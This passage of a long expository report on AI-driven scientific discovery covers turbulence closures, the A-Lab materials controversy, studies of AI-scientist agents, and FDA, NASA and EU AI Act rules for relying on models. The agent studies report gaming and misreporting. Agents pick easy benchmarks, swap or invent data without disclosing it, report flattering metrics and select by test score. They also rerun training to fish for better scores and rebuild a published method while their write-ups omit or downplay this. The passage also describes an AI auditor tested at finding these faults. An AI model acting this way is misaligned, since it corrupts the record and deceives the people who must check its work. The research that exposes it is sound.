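In *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization*, Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also built the 2020 formula into MOM6, a more realistic ocean model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, and eventually got it to run. Jakhar and colleagues write that the additional filtering of the formula's output in this work gave promising results. Zanna, in *Data-driven equation discovery ocean model*, reports that the new version reduced errors in the average currents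 and in the flow's energy at a range of resolutions. This repair changed how the simulation used the formula, unlike the 2025 repair, which changed the formula itself.

Some researchers now run large online tests. In *Benchmarking of Machine Learning Ocean Subgrid Parameterizations in an Idealized Model*, Ross, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 148 closures in a running ocean model and scored them on 19 measures. Researchers still often run offline tests first, partly because they need less computing. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) compares a discovered ocean closure with a theoretical one on stored data and leaves tests in ocean models to future work. Its search also missed a time-dependent part of the theory because the stored snapshots were too far apart.

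### What the researchers contributed

Jakhar and colleagues credit AI with a "critical role" in the 2025 result. They acknowledge that someone could have derived the new term decades earlier, but say nobody had because it was unclear why the gradient formula failed and most researchers had moved on to stable, friction-like closures. The search also provided evidence, hard to get by hand, that a few Taylor terms did better than the many alternatives in a library of 930, with no need for friction or memory.

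People took the decisive steps, however. They worked out that the old formula transferred no energy, made energy transfer part of the selection, and recognised the new term as part of a Taylor expansion. Under the old criterion, the search had returned the faulty formula every time, even with a library of more than 500 terms. The climate scientist Tapio Schneider, who edited the journal that published the earlier study, wrote in a commentary on it that including energy transfer could force higher-order terms into the formula (Schneider, 2024). This happened the following year. A researcher who knew that the old formula transferred no energy could have tried the next Taylor term without any search.

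The derivation is also a better reason to trust the formula in new flows than its fit to four simulated ones. The formula's coefficients depend only on the filter, so none are tuned to the training data. The formula should become unreliable as the grid gets coarser, because a Taylor expansion with only a few terms is accurate only when the filter is narrow compared with the swirls.

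## 2023–2026: Robot laboratories and AI agents that run whole studies

In the studies described so far, people chose the question, supplied the data and judged the result. Robot laboratories and AI agents now do some or all of this work. The A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, plans chemical syntheses, carries them out and identifies the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. By March 2024, other chemists had concluded that it had not discovered any new materials.

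### How the A-Lab worked

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, as described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the corrected version of their *Nature* paper. They kept compounds that the calculations rated as stable or nearly stable, and removed any that appeared in the experimental records they searched. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. They chose the final targets according to which starting powders were available.

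For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggested up to five mixtures of powders. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the reactions seen so far to propose a better recipe. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments this way.

The laboratory had to identify each product from its X-ray pattern. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which appear as peaks in the pattern. The angles depend on the spacing of the atoms, and the heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where. Every crystalline compound therefore has a characteristic pattern, and a mixture gives overlapping patterns.

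A neural network made the first identification. The developers trained a separate network for each target on simulated patterns of known compounds that contained the same elements. They gave each network 200 versions of every pattern, with realistic flaws such as strained crystals and impurity peaks. They had no measured patterns for the targets, so they calculated the targets' patterns from the predicted structures. To read a new pattern, the software ran 100 copies of the network, each with half of certain connections switched off at random, and chose the most common answer. It used the share of copies that agreed as a measure of confidence.

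A second program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern a proposed structure should produce, then adjusts quantities such as the atomic spacing and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the match was poor, a person took over.

The network could only identify compounds from its training set, just as sparse regression can only include terms from its candidate library. All 100 copies were limited to the same list of compounds, so their agreement did not rule out a compound missing from that list.

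### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were disordered. According to Chemistry World, they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

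A crystal is disordered in this sense if two or more elements are randomly distributed over the same set of positions. The calculations behind the Materials Project cannot represent a position that is half iron and half manganese, so the database lists only ordered structures, in which every position has a definite element. The calculations also predict stability at absolute zero, whereas heat favours random arrangements. They can therefore predict a "new" ordered compound when the furnace will produce a disordered version that chemists have already made.

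The two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. Take a simple row of atoms in which two elements alternate. The ordered row repeats every two atoms instead of every one, which adds extra peaks to the pattern. Compared with the main peaks, their strength is roughly

((a − b) / (a + b))²,

where a and b are the numbers of electrons in the two kinds of atom. For magnesium (12) and iron (26), the extra peaks are about 14% as strong as the main ones. For manganese (25) and iron, they are only 0.04% as strong, which is far too weak to see in one of the A-Lab's eight-minute scans. In the disordered version, the extra peaks disappear and the main ones stay the same.

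An expert could notice that the extra peaks were missing for magnesium and iron, but such a scan can't show how manganese and iron are arranged, however good the software is. A program that minimises the total mismatch could accept the ordered structure in both cases, since the missing peaks are a small part of the pattern. Similarly, the turbulence formula passed its offline tests because the small remainder it left out hardly affected the error score.

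### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to criticism from Robert Palgrave, a co-author of the re-analysis. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder gave new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients, but conceded that a human could do a better refinement. He added that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That evidence does not resolve the criticism about disorder, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

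*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous discovery. The correction came more than two years after the original paper.

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Last words of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |

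Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that they removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36. For the remaining four, the pattern could also have come from other known compounds. They write that "novel" had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

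In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the critics' main point about novelty and acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The correction also gives some support to the A-Lab's identifications, because the 36 confirmed patterns could be matched well only by including the target, and outside reviewers checked this analysis. But Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so their 36 successes are compatible with Leeman and colleagues' finding. This is a reasonable way to score a robot that follows recipes, but a poor way to count discoveries, because the disordered version may already be in the literature.

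Every attempt by the A-Lab to make the lanthanum–manganese oxide La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the calculations were probably wrong for this target and two others. Physical experiments can reveal such errors, which further calculations by the same method would repeat.

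### How AI scientist systems are built

Most AI scientist systems have no robots and study machine learning, where an experiment consists of running code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the systems' work into four stages: generating hypotheses, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The systems are built around a language model inside a scaffold, a program that sends the model prompts, passes its requests to tools such as a code runner, adds the results to the conversation and repeats this until the work is finished.

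The systems differ mainly in how much they leave to people. The first version of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, worked from code templates. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* reports that it produced a paper for less than $15. The second version needs no templates. It tries several experiments at once, picks the most promising and branches out from those. Agent Laboratory moves from a literature review through planning and experiments to a report, and lets users comment at any stage. Carl and Zochi cannot continue past certain checkpoints until a human expert has verified the work. Robin, a biomedical system, relies on people to run its laboratory experiments.

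In 2025, a workshop blind-reviewed three papers by the second version of The AI Scientist, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, warn against drawing strong conclusions from such acceptances. They raise another form of the multiple-testing problem, in which a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes because papers are cheap to generate.

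### An invented task for exposing hidden faults

Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist follow ordinary rules of good research. They invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of symbols, each with a shape (triangle, square, circle or diamond) and a colour (red, green, blue or yellow). A hidden rule decides whether the row is accepted or rejected. If the rule is "exactly two triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", then the row red triangle, blue square, green triangle, red circle is accepted. The system has to develop a machine-learning method that predicts whether each row is accepted, then write a paper about the method.

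The researchers used this task to test for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only favorable metrics, and selecting results by their test scores.

**Easy benchmarks.** Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to very hard. The datasets' names were random codes, but each came with an invented "best score so far", which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist clearly preferred easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the best scores but only 18% when it could not.

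To check whether the systems had used test labels in training, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of those labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%, and a higher score would suggest a leak. They ran each system 20 times and found no leak, but found that the systems had changed the data. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71%, above the expected maximum of 70%, because it had used only part of the dataset. In another run, Agent Laboratory made up its own data, with the stated aim of saving time. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

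Five of The AI Scientist's runs exceeded the ceiling, three of them with perfect scores. The system had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated, and it did not always report this in its papers. Either change can push a score past the ceiling. On a random sample of 500 test rows with 30% of labels flipped, even a perfect method's score would typically vary by about 2 percentage points. Newly generated data may contain no flipped labels at all, so a score of 100% is possible. A reader who saw only the paper would think such a score meant the method was excellent.

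Luo and colleagues tested whether two AI systems would favour flattering results by giving them two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers could make either measure look worse by flipping labels mostly in one kind of row. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, even when it was less flattering. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported both in 22 of its 40 runs. In another 16, it reported neither and substituted measures that nobody had asked for. The researchers found no sign of deliberate misuse, but the choices had no scientific basis.

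**Selection by test score.** Both systems use a language model to compare finished experiments and choose which to develop or report. This choice should not depend on test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked each system to choose again. The table shows how often each system chose the highest- and lowest-ranked experiments, in 200 trials per condition.

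| Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let the test scores affect their choice, and The AI Scientist relied on them heavily. The reversed sets are artificial, since a method that does badly in training rarely does best on the test, but choosing by test score also inflates results in ordinary cases. If five methods are equally good and chance typically moves each test score by 1 percentage point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Yang and colleagues' equation-finding agent had the same weakness.

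The study covered only two systems, with language models from 2025 or earlier. However, a better language model would not necessarily stop the systems from selecting by test score, because that behavior comes partly from how the developers built them. Hiding the test scores until the final evaluation would prevent it.

### An AI auditor with and without the logs

Many of these faults leave no trace in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues measured how much harder this makes them to detect, using an AI auditor built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They told the auditor which fault to look for, and it answered yes or no. In one condition they gave it only the paper, and in the other they also gave it the code and the logs, which record every step of the work.

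| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. The logs and code helped most with detecting leaked data, which is easy to confirm from the lines of code that split the dataset. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for any paper by an AI scientist.

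An accuracy of 74% is still too low for the auditor to work alone. It caught 78% of the faults but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 100 out of 1,000 projects had a particular fault, the auditor would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. Its accuracy in real use could also be different, because the researchers planted some faults by hand, including most of those that rarely or never occurred naturally, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

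### How agents handled evidence in 25,000 runs

Researchers can also use logs to study how an agent reached its conclusion. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to follow a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution from a limited sample.

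The researchers had a language model label each step in an agent's record as a hypothesis, a piece of evidence, a test, a judgement, a change of belief or a commitment to a conclusion. The model then linked steps that depended on one another. For example, if an agent measured something and no later step used the result, the record counted as containing ignored evidence.

| Pattern | Share of records |
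|---|---|
| The agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It never changed a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Not all of these records show bad science. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural tasks, at 82%, but an agent that follows a fixed procedure may have no belief to revise. The 60% figure for tasks that required hypotheses is a better guide to how these agents handled real uncertainty. Untested claims were more common in those tasks, at 63%. The labels also depend on the judgement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test.

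Poor handling of evidence went along with unreliable results. In the two hardest domains, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. Giving an agent the first steps of an earlier successful run did not help on these tasks. It improved only when it received nearly the whole solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the study's percentages are not estimates for the agents of late 2026. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the study's statistical analysis could explain, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%, which makes it more likely that newer models will do better. However, the stronger models in the study reasoned in much the same pattern as the weaker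 ones, even though they knew more and carried out procedures more accurately.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process these agents follow cannot justify the knowledge they produce. This is a fair objection to trusting a conclusion because an agent reached it, but a scientist can still test the conclusion independently. If an agent names the right ions for poor reasons, a new chemical test will confirm the answer.

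### Agents given unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested newer models on real research. They took the main questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each to an agent and asked the original authors to grade the result. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. Both of the agents' papers failed, with grades of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

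One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began to argue that no detector based on the model's internal workings could succeed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Even if the agent reported each failed experiment correctly, the general claim would not follow, because six failures are little evidence about untried methods.

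The agent's own reviewing program made the same objection and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. The task may have contributed, because it required a paper and did not let the agent say that it had found no answer.

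These agents did revise their beliefs. One dropped its paper's main claim after a rival method performed better in a fair comparison. But they often gave up good hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misreport results. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five.

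A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had similar problems, although this agent did find a realistic dataset. The evidence is still thin because there were only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. Several members of the core team disclose in the paper that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. The team has published the graders' reviews and, for one of the two studies, the full logs and the agent's paper, so that others can check the team's interpretation.

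### Write-ups that overstated weak results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. The benchmark was the gain from a method in a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Adjusted for training time, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

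Both write-ups suggested otherwise. When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. If chance typically moves a score by 1 point, the best of ten runs will make a useless method look about 1.5 points better than it is. The models' records show that both recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were.

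In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Sol had instead recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. This may be because Epoch AI's task rewarded a higher score, while the other task was to write a paper that experts would accept. With so few runs, this is only a guess, but *Inference after coding agents* also found that agents' behavior varied with the setting. An agent's good behavior in one study is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in the next.

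Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the human-written paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but its write-up did not mention this. The researchers noticed because the model had searched the code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. These results come from a single task, and its designers expect to add others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Hong reported that none of six models, including these two, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

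Finding such problems takes a lot of human time. Owen and Bye had to check every result their models reported. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on their agents' logs, according to their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

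## 2023–2026: What must be shown before engineers and doctors rely on a model

Few teams can check every model as closely as Kirgis and colleagues checked their agents' work, so engineers and regulators in safety-critical fields decide how much evidence a model needs based on how it will be used. The same formula needs less evidence when it helps a designer choose which prototype to build than when it is used to decide when to disconnect an overheating battery.

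Much of this approach comes from NASA, which published its first standard for models and simulations in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) adapted several of NASA's ideas for medical devices in its 2018 verification and validation standard, V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then built on V&V 40 in its guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), and in its draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025).

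### From a question to a level of evidence

Under V&V 40, a team begins with the question it wants to answer, which must be about the real world rather than the model. In a talk on the 2023 guidance, the FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan (2024) gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question too broad to use. A better one is whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load engineers expect.

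The team then defines the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering the question. This includes what the model represents, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will have.

Next, the team rates the model risk, which combines two things. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA draft has two invented examples:

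- A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants an AI model alone to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high.
- A factory uses an AI camera system to check how full its vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the influence low and the overall risk medium.

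A badly filled vial is just as dangerous when the company also measures samples. The FDA rates this consequence without regard to how a company uses the model, so other evidence can lower only the model's influence.

The risk rating determines how rigorous the tests must be. In a laboratory test of a device, for example, the team could compare the model with one sample, several samples, or enough samples for a statistical analysis. A medium risk could justify using several. Under the FDA draft, a company whose evidence turns out too weak can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, collect more data, introduce safety controls, change the type of model, or narrow or abandon the intended use.

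ASME (2026) published a full worked example for the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone. In the example, a model simulates a standard fatigue test to identify the worst-case size, which engineers can then test physically.

### What the FDA recommends, and for which models

The 2023 device guidance is final but not binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes purely statistical or machine-learning models. If a model combines both kinds, the guidance applies only to the physics-based part.

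Pathmanathan lists eight kinds of evidence that a manufacturer could submit. They include checks of the code, comparisons with laboratory, animal or clinical data, and reasons for choosing the equations. The FDA recommends that every submission cover software errors, numerical errors and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour. A good fit to the data used to tune the model counts as evidence but not as validation, which requires independent data.

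Manufacturers should explain before testing why the planned tests would provide enough evidence, and afterwards whether the actual results do. The FDA recommends discussing the plan with the agency before testing starts. Agreeing on a plan in advance makes it harder to drop an awkward test or loosen a threshold.

The 2025 draft extends the method to AI models, including those based purely on data. Under the draft, companies should test a model on data independent of those used to develop it, for example from a different clinical trial or health system, and justify any overlap. If a person will work with the model, they should evaluate the two together. They should also monitor a model that stays in use, because new inputs may differ from the training data. The US health department's database still listed the FDA document as a draft in July 2026.

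### NASA's ratings and warning labels

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current version of NASA-STD-7009, covers every kind of model the agency uses. It rates influence and consequence on five levels each. The table shows NASA's suggested ratings, which projects can adjust. "Full" marks a clear case for following all 43 of the standard's requirements. "Discretion" means project managers decide together with NASA's Technical Authority, which acts as a check on them. A dash means there is no pressing need to apply the standard.

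| Role of the model in the decision | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: only evidence | – | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| 4: main evidence | – | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| 3: equal to other evidence | – | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| 2: limited support | – | – | – | Discretion | Discretion |
| 1: minimal support | – | – | – | – | Discretion |

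NASA also has rules for using a model after development. The team must record the model's permissible uses and the range of conditions in which it has verified and validated the model. Anyone who goes beyond those limits must attach a warning, which NASA calls a placard, to the results. It must state which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. Reports to decision-makers must include an estimate of the uncertainty or a clear statement that none is available.

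NASA requires teams to rate a model and its results on eleven factors, such as data quality and the extent of validation, and to report the ratings. It does not require them to reach any particular level. NASA advises against combining the ratings, since excellent record-keeping cannot make up for missing tests.

ESRD, which sells simulation software and so has a commercial interest, objects in *Trustworthiness in Simulation* that a model can comply fully with the ASME and NASA standards and still lack error measures for the decision it supports. The objection is partly right, because compliance alone does not prove that a prediction is accurate enough. But NASA requires each project to record its own acceptance criteria, so project managers can insist on a maximum error.

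NASA (2026) added advice on AI models in a handbook for the standard. Teams should show that they had enough training data to fit every parameter, that the data included abnormal conditions, and that they looked for coincidental patterns. They should also check whether the training data were "too clean" for a model that will receive noisy inputs.

### One battery formula, three uses

Suppose a program analyses measurements from new lithium-ion cells at currents of 1 to 10 amperes and returns the formula H = 0.03I², where H is the heat in watts and I is the current in amperes. The formula is physically plausible, because a current through a resistance of 0.03 ohms produces that much heat. At 10 amperes, the formula gives 3 watts. If each watt warms the cell by 8°C, on a 30°C day the cell settles at 54°C, below a safety limit of 60°C.

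A cell's resistance usually rises with age. If it has risen by half, the cell produces 4.5 watts of heat and settles at 66°C. Held-out measurements from new cells would not reveal this. The formula also omits the chemical reactions that release extra heat and can start a fire in a badly overheated cell, because none of the test cells got that hot.

The next table applies the methods above to three uses of the formula. The entries are illustrations, not requirements from a battery standard.

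| | Screen designs | Replace a heat test | Control a safety cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which 10 of 200 battery packs should we build? | Will this pack stay below 60°C at full load? | Should the pack disconnect now? |
| Result of an error | Wasted prototype or lost good design | Unsafe pack goes on sale | Fire |
| NASA rating | Influence 5, minor harm: discretion | Influence 4, significant harm: full | Influence 5, catastrophic harm: full |
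| Evidence | Unit check, held-out cells, correct ranking of a few known packs | New tests on fresh and aged cells in several packs, with error bars | The same, plus tests in the working controller with faulty sensors and overheated cells |
| Permitted range | Same cell type; warning on results above 10 amperes | Only the currents, temperatures and ages tested | The same, with automatic checks during use |
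| Fallback | Physical test of every pack built | Physical test outside the range or near the limit | Separate sensor that disconnects the pack |
| Who signs | Lead designer | Project manager and an independent engineer | The same, plus the head of product safety |

When the company uses the formula for screening, the formula alone determines which packs get built. Selecting an unsafe pack does little harm, because a physical test will catch it before anyone sells it. But the company will never test the best design if the formula rejects it. Building and testing a few randomly chosen rejects would show how often this happens.

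**Replacing the test.** The company has now tested similar packs for heat, but not the new one. It needs a formula that accounts for age, and it must know how large the formula's errors are. Suppose the improved formula predicts the temperature rise to within 10%. On a 30°C day, a pack predicted to warm by 24°C should reach at most 56.4°C, so it passes. A pack predicted to warm by 28°C could reach 60.8°C, so the company should test it physically.

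The physical test is not perfect either, since testing three new cells shows little about old ones. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP* (2025) proposes weighing the expected harm from a model's errors against its benefits and the risk of existing practice. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The paper's example is a program that classifies X-ray images of welds. By the same reasoning, a company could replace the heat test with an imperfect formula if it could show that the formula let fewer unsafe packs through.

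When the formula controls the cut-off, its output affects its later inputs, because disconnecting the pack changes the current and the temperature. Tests on stored data are therefore not enough, just as they were not enough for the turbulence formula, which failed only in running simulations. The company has to test the whole controller, including what it does when a sensor fails.

A separate sensor that disconnects the pack at a fixed temperature would reduce the formula's influence from 5 to about 2, much as the sample measurements do for the vials. The possible harm would still be catastrophic, but NASA's rating would fall from "full" to "discretion". The sensor works as a safeguard only if it can detect the danger in time and does not share a fault with the controller.

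### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The FDA's documents are recommendations, but the EU AI Act is binding law and requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

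- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Organisations that use such a system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty does not require a person to approve every output. When a battery has to be disconnected within a second, nobody has time to approve it, so oversight would have to consist of monitoring the system and being able to override it or take it out of service. A competent person may still miss a wrong formula.

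These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the part of the Act containing the oversight duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

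The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify how companies can comply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the published standards will create a presumption of conformity: authorities will presume that a company that follows them has met the corresponding duties.

The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research and development, along with their output. It also exempts most research and testing of an AI system before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. An AI scientist built only for research is therefore exempt. A scientist's use of a general-purpose chatbot does not make the chatbot exempt, though it would not normally make it high-risk either.

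The exemption no longer applies once a company uses the research system itself commercially. It is less clear whether the Act covers a formula that the system found. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs from its inputs, while a controller that calculates 0.03I² only does arithmetic. Such a controller may fall outside the Act even though AI found its formula, but ordinary product-safety law would still apply.

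### Where the rules fit discovered models badly

These rules all focus on how people use a model, so they place few demands on the search that produced it. The FDA draft excludes drug discovery, and the EU exempts research. These exemptions are reasonable because most research ideas never reach a patient or a product. But a later reviewer may need records that only the original researchers could have kept.

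A discovered formula also has no obvious place in the FDA's device guidance. In the FDA webinar, Pathmanathan acknowledged that there is no clear line between data-driven and physics-based models. The formula 0.03I² is data-driven if a program chose it only because it fit the data, but an engineer can derive the same formula from the physics of electrical resistance. A long formula that nobody can derive would probably fall outside the guidance, and the device's manufacturer could give no physical reason for the formula's form. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, notes that even a physical reason is weaker evidence than validation, because it does not involve testing the model's predictions.

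The largest gap concerns the search history. The FDA draft describes a development stage in which a company typically compares "a small number of trained AI models", whereas an equation search may score millions of formulas. The FDA asks companies to explain how they chose the model's inputs and which data they used at each step, but does not explicitly ask how many candidates they rejected. NASA requires teams to keep the data and software used in development. A reviewer could use these to rerun the search, but programs such as PySR change formulas at random, so the result may differ unless the team also saved the settings and random seed.

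NASA's advice to have enough data for every parameter can be misleading here because it ignores all the other formulas the program could have chosen. The battery formula has only one parameter, so by that advice a handful of readings would seem sufficient. Checking for coincidental patterns is more relevant, but it is hard to do without knowing how wide the search was.

A company can partly make up for the missing history by freezing the formula and then running new physical tests. These would probably expose a chance fit, but tests within the original range of currents could not rule out rival formulas whose predictions differ only at higher currents. A reviewer with a list of those rivals could request a test at the current where their predictions differ most.

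NASA requires reports to include the education, training and experience of a model's developers, which makes little sense if an AI agent wrote the model. A project could instead report the qualifications of the people who checked and adopted it. Those people would also need the agent's original logs, because Owen and Bye found that an agent's write-up can be misleading. NASA also requires a record of a model's assumptions and the reasons for them, and an agent's account of these could also be misleading. It would be safer for the search software to save every formula and score automatically in a file that the agent cannot edit.

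## 2025–2026: Machine-found models in biology and drug research

Biologists have fewer exact laws to check a formula against than engineers, who can check a battery formula against the physics of electrical resistance. Energy conservation holds inside a cell, but nobody can use it to work out how strongly one gene affects another or how quickly an immune response fades. The requirements biologists can place on a formula are mostly qualitative. For example, a concentration cannot fall below zero, and an enzyme's output levels off once it has more raw material than it can process.

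Many important quantities also cannot be observed directly, such as the number of active immune cells inside a living patient's tumour. Doctors cannot assign harmful exposures to people, so much of the human data comes from medical records, where confounding is common. Even perfect measurements may not be enough to identify the right mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same data.

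### Two tumours with the same growth curve

Suppose the cells of one tumour divide at a rate of 0.5 per day and die at a rate of 0.3 per day. If the tumour has N cells, it grows at

dN/dt = (0.5 − 0.3)N = 0.2N.

In another patient's tumour, the cells divide at a rate of 0.3 per day and die at 0.1, so net growth is also 0.2N. Both tumours double in size every 3.5 days. An equation finder given the cell counts should return dN/dt = 0.2N for both. This formula correctly describes their growth and will pass any test on held-out counts from the untreated tumours.

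The two patients then receive a drug that halves the rate of division.

| | Fast-dividing tumour | Slow-dividing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Division rate, untreated | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Death rate | 0.3 | 0.1 |
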